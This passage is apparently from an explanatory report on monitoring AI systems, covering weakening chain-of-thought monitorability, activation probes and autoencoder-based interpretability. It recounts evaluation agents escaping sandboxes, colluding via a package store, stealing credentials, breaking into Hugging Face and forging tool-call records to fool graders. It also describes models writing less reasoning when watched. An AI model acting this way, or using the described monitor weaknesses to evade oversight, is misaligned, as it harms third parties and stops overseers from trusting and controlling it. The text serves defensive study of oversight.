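Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release trial, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If a bank mentions its monitor in the assistant's instructions, the assistant could therefore write less reasoning for the monitor to check.

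The developers' own results agree with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is also less monitorable than earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main test, a monitor reads only the inputs and the chain of thought, and OpenAI measures how much of the model's known misbehaviour it detects. OpenAI ran the tests both with and without incentives for the model to avoid detection. The system card extracts in *Astra is hard to monitor* describe the decline as a drop in the amount of incriminating information in the chain of thought.

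OpenAI concludes that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors when testers instruct them to. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages within innocent-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra is also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes this as a seesaw, in which models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. For an operator, fewer violations mean less harm but also fewer known cases on which to check whether the monitor still works.

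Part of the decline seems to come from progress in building models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the ability to solve problems without written reasoning partly to better text prediction, the goal of the first stage of training, and partly to some changes in network design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, as can training on text produced by other models. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

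An operator can't inspect a closed model's design to see how much step-by-step computation it can do without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have outside evaluators verify this for each company's leading models. The evaluators could rely on interviews with employees, so companies would not have to reveal the designs.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Taylor, the lead author of both AISI reports, said in a personal comment on the May report that overseers can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, but may currently face an easy version of the task.

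### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without OpenAI noticing. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each was supposed to work in its own sandbox, without access to the internet or to other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and many of these were probably impossible. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages.

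METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test assigned scores. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's account of the events shows how far its awareness lagged behind the agents:

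| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A security tool flagged network scanning; on-call staff let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the system and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No link to a wider attack |
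| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in public data | No link to a wider attack |
| 11–13 July | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data | No link to a wider attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool raised an alert; staff stopped the test and found the connection to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had published news of the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

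The agents' written reasoning contained plenty of evidence. METR read raw chains of thought in which agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined it anyway. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that its models had written very explicitly about trying to deceive automated graders. But nobody was reading the reasoning as it was produced, because OpenAI's reasoning monitors had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and did not cover this research.

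OpenAI has since extended them. It states that its current system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is OpenAI's own claim about a hypothetical, but the timing is plausible. The new message board appeared at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 60 hours later. OpenAI's target is to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they have a further 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour would cover both steps.

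The claim is weaker as evidence of how well monitoring works in general. OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and its claim doesn't include how many harmless runs the monitor would also have flagged. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alarms across millions of records. He concludes that reasoning monitors offer little practical protection. That conclusion goes too far for a system that was never switched on, but his objection shows why the number of harmless runs flagged needs to be measured.

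Two of OpenAI's other claims are based on experiments. It ran the auto-review system on recorded runs from the incident, and in preliminary results the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and harness that Codex customers use, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. Together, the results suggest that a customer's agent would have been less likely to attack outside infrastructure, and more likely to be stopped, than the agents in the incident.

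METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which agents had faked the record of some tool calls. Every case it found was a small and obvious trial, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer, and showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on chains of thought may have played a part. If so, the incident supports the case for leaving reasoning out of the reward.

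OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in the transcripts it received, but the two may describe different runs, since OpenAI's statement appears in a passage about training. Either way, an operator should have the servers that run the tools keep a separate log of what the tools did, so that a monitor can compare it with the agent's record.

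METR's investigation also showed that a model can misread other agents' transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits over six days. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A live monitor built on a similar model could make the same mistake.

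As far as the two reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during the attack. Henry (2026) emphasizes this in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, arguing that probes would provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. He concedes that the tools are immature and that he has not shown that his own probes work on agents that know about them.

Better detection alone would not have been enough. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but still advised that the run could continue. Even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board. Staff might have responded the same way to an alert from a reasoning monitor. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30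 minutes that an alert is false, and the company is working on software to end a test if nobody answers. After an incident of its own during a cybersecurity test, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

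## Detecting problems in activations with probes

A probe reads activations, so in principle it can detect a problem that doesn't appear in the model's output. Google and the Japanese internet company Rakuten already run probes in live services, but both use them to check what users type, not how the model reasons. Probes that monitor a model's own conduct are mostly experimental.

### How to build a probe

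Suppose the bank runs its assistant on an open-weight model and wants to catch false reports, in which the assistant tells a customer that a failed transfer went through. Its engineers need a definition precise enough that two people applying it would agree. They then collect and label conversations with and without false reports. The two groups should otherwise match, because if all the false reports concern foreign transfers, the engineers may end up with a detector of foreign transfers instead.

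A label can cover a whole conversation or a small part of it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a paper from the AI company Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each conversation into chunks and label them separately. Each chunk contained one request, action or explanation. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the request is labeled harmful and the refusal harmless. A single label for the whole conversation would have trained the probe to classify the refusal as harmful too.

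The engineers next run the labelled conversations through the bank's model and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. On these they train the probe. The simplest kind is the linear probe, whose score is the weighted sum given earlier:

score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of activations for one token. With only three activations, x = (1.5, 0.5, 2), weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5. The logistic function turns this into a probability:

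p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 0.92

Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model's own weights, until the probabilities fit the labels. Each example has a label y, which is 1 for a false report and 0 for an honest one. For each example, the training program adds a small multiple of (y − p)x to w. If a false report gets a probability of only 0.3, the program adds a small multiple of 0.7x, which raises the score of that example and of others with similar activations. After many rounds, w points in the direction that best separates the two groups.

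The engineers then test the probe on data from a different source, such as other kinds of payment or a later month. Testing it on a random tenth of the original examples would make it look better than it is, because those examples share the quirks of the ones used to train it.

In deployment, software computes the probe's score as the model runs. Khatri's library can apply a probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or to every token the model writes. The library doesn't include trained probes, so operators have to supply their own.

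### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe gives one score per token, but the bank has to decide about a whole message. Combining the scores is called pooling, and whether the probe works at all can depend on the pooling method.

Suppose an input has 10,000 tokens, in which 10 consecutive harmful tokens score +6 and the rest score −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. The harmless tokens pull the mean down to (10 × 6 − 9,990 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.992, so a probe that averages over the whole input misses the attack. A probe that uses the highest mean over any 10 consecutive tokens gets +6 and catches it.

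Taking the highest single score would also catch the attack, but false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, about 10 per cent of harmless 10,000-token inputs will raise an alarm, and so will almost every harmless 900,000-token input. The table compares the attack with a harmless input in which a single stray token scores +6.

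| Pooling method | How it works | Attack | Harmless input with one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the scores | −1.992 | −1.9992 |
| Maximum | Takes the highest score | +6 | +6 |
| Rolling mean | Takes the highest average of 10 consecutive scores | +6 | −1.2 |
| Moving average | Averages each new score with the previous result and takes the highest value | +5.99 | +2 |
| Attention | Gives tokens unequal, learned weights | +2.2 | −1.2 |

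Attention pooling computes

score = Σ exp(aⱼ)sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

where sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is a second learned number for how much that token matters. The table assumes a = 7 for the tokens that score +6 and 0 for the rest, so that each of the former counts about 1,100 times as much. That is enough in 10,000 tokens. In 900,000 tokens the same attack would score −1.9, because the harmless tokens still outweigh it.

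### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, since a security engineer and a criminal may ask about the same weakness.

The training set contained 3,175 examples, nearly all short: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The researchers used separate data to choose the alarm threshold and tested the probes on other kinds of input. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or within a similar amount of code. They discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request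 also appeared in the training data.

Training on long inputs as well would have cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a design that would work on long inputs after training on short ones. One design, MultiMax, has several separately learned scorers, takes the highest token score from each and adds these scores together. Another computes attention-weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data.

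| Monitor | Long harmless inputs flagged (per cent) | Long attacks missed (per cent) | Known jailbreaks missed (per cent) | Newly disguised attacks missed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
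| MultiMax probe | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Best AlphaEvolve design | 1.7 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The mean-pooled probe missed almost every long attack, much as in the worked example, and the ordinary attention probe did little better. Attention pooling therefore raised too few alarms on long inputs, although the paper says at one point that it raises too many. Rolling windows prevented most of these misses without any long training data, and the researchers selected that design for further tests. AlphaEvolve's result is harder to compare because the system received feedback on long inputs during its search.

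The selected probe missed few known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. But it missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to conceal them, and 26 per cent of attacks that built up over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed about half as many of both. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite other work arguing that a defence against such attacks may be impossible. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to a language model lowered the overall error.

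Google has used these findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, not from the live service. More importantly for oversight, the probes examine only what users send, and the researchers leave probing Gemini's reasoning and answers to future work. A bank with such a probe might catch a customer asking for malware, but the probe wouldn't show whether the assistant had misread an amount or made a false report.

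Alfano and colleagues cover more of the conversation with a probe that scores every token of the prompt and of the model's output, including its reasoning and tool calls. The probe updates a running summary at each token, so the score also reflects earlier messages. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 per cent of a set of difficult harmless conversations. It then detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a large language model, reading the text. With 64 users at once and an extra GPU for the probe, the system's output slowed by 0.6 per cent.

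They also replayed recorded attacks on their model and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. This estimate is probably optimistic, because recorded attacks can't adapt to the probe and an attack counts as blocked even if the alarm comes only at the end of the model's response. The probe is also specific to cyber misuse. It can flag a model that is helping a criminal, but its training did not cover models that misbehave without being prompted to.

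### Detecting conversations with high stakes

A bank might also want a probe to flag conversations in which an error would matter most, so it can check them more carefully. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), using activations from layer 31 of 80. They count an interaction as high-stakes if the text indicates that it could lead to significant harm.

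GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked for examples directly, particular words revealed their labels, so the researchers had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages about each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple program could classify by counting words.

They tested the probe on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to use tools. Its average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Attention and mean pooling both worked well, and taking the maximum usually did worse. Google found the reverse because its probe detected a different property. A request for malware may take up one sentence, but how much is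 at stake often depends on the whole conversation.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes cases, the probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests for deception by agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification, which is similar to the bank's false reports, had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8 per cent of cases at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

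Despite the filtering, individual words misled the probe. It classified as high-stakes a question about whether it was wrong to use the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes and phrases such as "minor wound" lowered the score even when the danger was real, and the probe failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A harmful request also scored lower when it followed a harmless one about planning a trip to Barcelona.

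McKenzie and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label the test data, so their results partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, although human annotators mostly gave the same labels. Their most useful finding for operators is that the probe improved significantly after adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it is used, a number that a bank could collect from its own records in an afternoon.

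### Following the score through a chain of thought

Unlike these probes, the one in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) was built to forecast what a model will do next. It estimates at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought how likely the final answer is to be harmful. The paper calls the resulting curve a probe trajectory and tests the method on seven open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

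The estimate at a single token is nearly useless, because it moves by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore pool everything up to the current token. The probe first converts each token's activations into a shorter list of features. For each feature it keeps the highest value so far:

zₜ = max(z₁, …, zₜ)

and it computes the probability from these maxima. The result is a much steadier curve that can still rise or fall.

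On a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts, the average AUROC was 0.925 with maximum pooling, 0.913 with mean pooling and 0.72 with the last token alone. Language models predicting the same outcome from the chain of thought scored between 0.66 and 0.88, though they did not see the prompt. An earlier abstract by Chrabąszcz and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML covered four models and reported that mean pooling was close to random. The later version reverses this, so an operator should compare pooling methods on its own data before relying on either result.

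The shape of the curve is also informative. The researchers trained a second classifier on features such as the curve's slope, its variability and the level at which it settled. When a probe's AUROC fell below 0.70 on a new dataset, using these features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average. They helped little where the probe already worked well.

Cases in which the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful matter most, because a monitor that reads the text will miss them. They made up 3 to 12 per cent of samples, depending on the model and dataset. The probe detected about 40 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and the shape of the curve made no statistically significant difference. That is much better than no detection, but the probe would still miss most of these answers.

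Mistakes were harder to predict than harm. On two sets of mathematics problems, the pooled probe's AUROC for wrong answers ranged from 0.31 to 0.76, so for some models it did worse than guessing. Features of the curve helped within one set of problems, but for five of the seven models this gain disappeared when the researchers trained on one set and tested on the other. However, the classifier came close to its best performance on mathematics after 5 per cent of the reasoning, while predictions of harm kept improving as the reasoning went on. An early warning of error would be useful in the bank example, where £50 is misread as £500, if researchers could make it accurate enough.

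### Rules that people can read

A fraud probe's score doesn't show what in the conversation looked fraudulent. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by detecting smaller elements and combining them using written rules. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", including creating content, making a threat, building trust, and the topics of taxation and personal information.

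For each element they collected about 300 short texts, such as threats of various kinds. They then asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. A small neural network learned from these recordings to estimate, for each new token, which of the 23 elements are present. Software keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far and checks it against the rules. The rule for phishing, for example, is

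create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

and the rule for a scammer who poses as a tax authority is

threaten AND taxation

When a rule fires, a reviewer can see which elements triggered it and at which words. An operator can change a rule without retraining the network if the elements it needs already exist. If the bank found that a rule flagged genuine letters from its own tax department, it could add a condition the same day.

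On the open model Mistral 7B, GAVEL's rules separated nine kinds of misuse from closely related harmless conversations with AUROC scores of at least 0.98 and false positive rates of 2 per cent or less. GPT-4, when told what to look for, did as well on plain text. But when the researchers padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell as low as 12 per cent in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85 per cent in all of them. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin after training on English examples, and added 0.21 milliseconds to the model's 31.8 milliseconds per token.

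Language models wrote both the training texts and the nine sets of misuse conversations, which may make the task easier than in practice. GAVEL flagged 8.8 per cent of harmless conversations in UltraChat, a general chat dataset, possibly because the rules usually covered a whole conversation. For example, a customer who asks the assistant to draft a letter and later gives her address could satisfy the phishing rule with two unrelated requests. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest better time windows as future work. They have released the code, and security researchers presented the method at the Black Hat conference in summer 2026. However, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described it as a research project.

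### Rakuten's own deployment

Rakuten is an operator that uses probes in its own service. It wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to its AI agents before the messages reached outside model providers, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. Goodfire built the system with Rakuten and gives the technical details in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

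Each message goes both to the model that answers the user and to a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The probe reads only the second model's activations to decide whether each token belongs to a piece of personal data. A bank that rents Gemini could therefore run the second model and the probe on its own computers without asking Google for access to Gemini's activations. But the second model's activations contain no information about how the rented model reasons, so the method can only check messages.

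Rakuten could not use customers' personal data for training, so the team trained classifiers on artificial messages and tested them on real ones, in English and Japanese. Ordinary probes performed much worse on the real messages. The team got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, which may be why a classifier trained on them worked better on unfamiliar text. The software also splits long messages into sections of 128 tokens, which reduces the problems probes have with long inputs.

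The best probe achieved an F1 score of 96 per cent, while the same small model scored 51 per cent when the team asked it to find the personal data itself. F1 combines the share of personal data that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. However, an even smaller language model that the team trained specifically for the task was as good as the probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and better at finding at least half of each item. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, concedes that such a model is sometimes the better choice. It claims that probes have an advantage because an operator can add more of them to the same small model at little extra cost.

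### From an alarm to an intention

Anyone can check whether a message contains personal data. A probe for deception is harder to judge because it is supposed to detect a state of the model. An alarm is not enough to conclude that the model intends to deceive, since training only guarantees that w separates the labelled examples.

Anything else that differs between those examples can produce the same result. In the stress tests from *Position*, existing deception probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation as deception. The probe in *AgentDecept* detected falsification by Gemini agents, but it used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model that had been given the transcripts. It therefore can't have detected any intention of Gemini's that wasn't evident in the text.

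*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that some probes respond to the intent to deceive and not to the subject matter. In its study of probes that compare a model's activations under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, the choice of instruction explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in how well the probes worked, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5 per cent. However, a model that obeys an instruction to lie may differ internally from one that lies unprompted, and operators worry mainly about unprompted lying.

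A better test removes the clues from the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model always gave the same answer. The researchers then added a hint favoring another answer and removed responses that mentioned the hint's source. Nobody could identify the false answers from the transcripts alone, yet the paper reports that its probes catch unverbalized deception. This is the strongest evidence here that activations can reveal something the text does not. But a model that switches its answer after a hint may have deferred to the hint without meaning to deceive anyone.

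Researchers can also check whether the direction a probe has found affects what the model does. They add the direction to the activations during a run, repeat this with unrelated directions and compare the results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did this with a direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers, which was found using 200 questions and tested on 617 others. In Qwen2 with 7 billion weights, moving from the lowest to the highest setting changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a perpendicular one by −0.3, and neither change was statistically significant.

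Many probes would do worse on this check, because a model's activations can contain information that it doesn't use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a direction a probe can read may not affect the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. The restricted probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but they became much better at changing the model's behaviour. Ordinary probes therefore seem to get part of their accuracy from activations that have little influence on what the model does.

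Passing the causal check wouldn't establish that the model intends to deceive. A direction that makes a model more deceptive when the host adds it might control role-play or obedience to a dishonest instruction. There may also be no single mechanism for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) predicts that simpler kinds of deception will each have their own mechanism, in which case a probe for one kind could miss the others.

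For most purposes the bank doesn't need to settle this. If a probe fires as the assistant tells a customer that her transfer went through, that is a good reason to hold the message and check the payment system, but it isn't enough on its own to report that the assistant lied.

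## Translating activations into words for an investigator

A probe detects a single property, which its training examples fix in advance. Suppose the bank's probe for false reports fires as the assistant tells a customer that her transfer went through. An investigator wants to know what led to the message. The assistant may have missed the payment system's error, or ignored it, or done something for which nobody has built a probe. To find out, the investigator needs a description of the activations that doesn't depend on a list of suspected problems. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into parts that people can label, while a natural language autoencoder describes the activations in sentences.

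### Splitting activations into features

A layer with 8,000 numbers has to represent far more than 8,000 concepts, so each number usually plays a part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind Rakuten's filter, tries to separate the concepts again. It learns a large set of directions, each a list of numbers as long as the layer's own, and rebuilds the activations x from a few of them:

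x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features at any one token. Take a layer with only three numbers, activations of (4, 1, 2), and two features with directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The network would find strengths of 2 and 1, because 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 2). In a common version, training chooses the directions that minimise

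loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using many features, and researchers set its size with λ.

The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes down what those passages have in common. If the top passages are all about failed payments, the label will be "failed payment".

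Such a label describes only the feature's strongest activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that weak activations often make no sense to a reader, and that features with a clear label stay inactive in many cases the label should cover. One cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. The "failed payment" feature might stay at zero when a customer has insufficient funds, because another feature covers those cases. An investigator who finds "failed payment" inactive therefore can't conclude that the assistant failed to detect the error.

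### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to learn fewer accidental patterns from its training data, and so handle unseen jailbreaks better. The classifier did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect.

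*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) covers a wider range of datasets. Sparse autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. Rakuten's good results with personal data may be one of these occasional wins. An operator that already has labelled examples should try an ordinary probe first.

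These tests are somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders, though. They measure how well a method detects a property researchers already defined and labelled, which is the task probes are designed for. An investigator would use a sparse autoencoder to find something nobody had thought to label, and a classification test can't show whether the autoencoder does that well.

In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and had adopted what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real problem. A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this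 approach compares interpretability with simpler black-box methods and keeps whichever works better, whether or not anyone understands the model better as a result. The pragmatic standard is the right one for an operator such as a bank, which pays for monitoring in order to catch problems. The objection matters more to a research lab, which may need to understand models better now to build monitors five years from now.

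### From labelled neurons to free text

In October 2024, the nonprofit research lab Transluce released Monitor, an early tool for this kind of investigation. It listed the neurons (individual units) that were most active while the open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer, each with a label from a language model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found single neurons useful for searching without labelled examples. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

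Later tools replaced the list of labels with a second model that answers questions. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* presents one such tool, the Predictive Concept Decoder, which reduces activations to a small set of concepts and uses those concepts to answer questions. Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations directly.

A model trained to answer questions about activations can take its answer from the wording of the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several such models at Anthropic, and simple rewording raised or lowered their scores by about 10 per cent. When asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one of them invented an explanation about memorable brand names. If the bank's investigator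 asks "Was the assistant hiding the error?", a fluent yes may reflect the question much more than the activations.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question from the investigator. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, that both start as copies of the model under study (the target). The verbaliser receives a prompt asking for a description, with the target's activations at one token inserted in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the original activations. If the estimate is close, the text must have carried much of the information in the activations.

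Training minimises the average squared error between the original activations h and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is what the reconstructor makes of it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

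FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activations every time, and 1 when it is perfect. The paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped an earlier stage of training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage broke off. Training both models on these summaries brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning began.

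The researchers tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what information the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores rose as reconstruction improved, but sometimes only slightly, as on a classification task where the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. The tests show that training improves the explanations, but not that activations are the best place to look for this information, since a language model that could read the whole conversation would probably do well on all five tasks.

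### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false explanation

The loss rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true, and a false statement close to the truth can help. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The name points to the right country and subject, so it may well bring the reconstruction closer to the original. When the researchers deleted single claims from explanations, deleting true ones damaged the reconstruction most, related false ones less, and unrelated false ones least. The effect was too noisy to use as a test of any one claim.

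The FVE is also an average over everything the activations represent. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses nearly a third of the variance, which could easily include whether the assistant registered a particular error message.

The two models could in theory develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

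A harder problem is that the verbaliser is a complete language model and can draw its own inferences. It may describe reasoning that would be plausible at that point in a conversation but that the target never carried out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this criticism and adds that nobody can trace an explanation back to the part of the activations that produced it. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are less able to introduce unsupported content because they perform only simple arithmetic.

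False claims about the text are easy to catch because the investigator can check them against it. They occurred at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use these patterns as rules of thumb when they read claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against the text. This assumes that the patterns also hold for those claims.

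### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and one case closely resembles the bank's false report. A user asked for a sum, which was 491, and told the model to use a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

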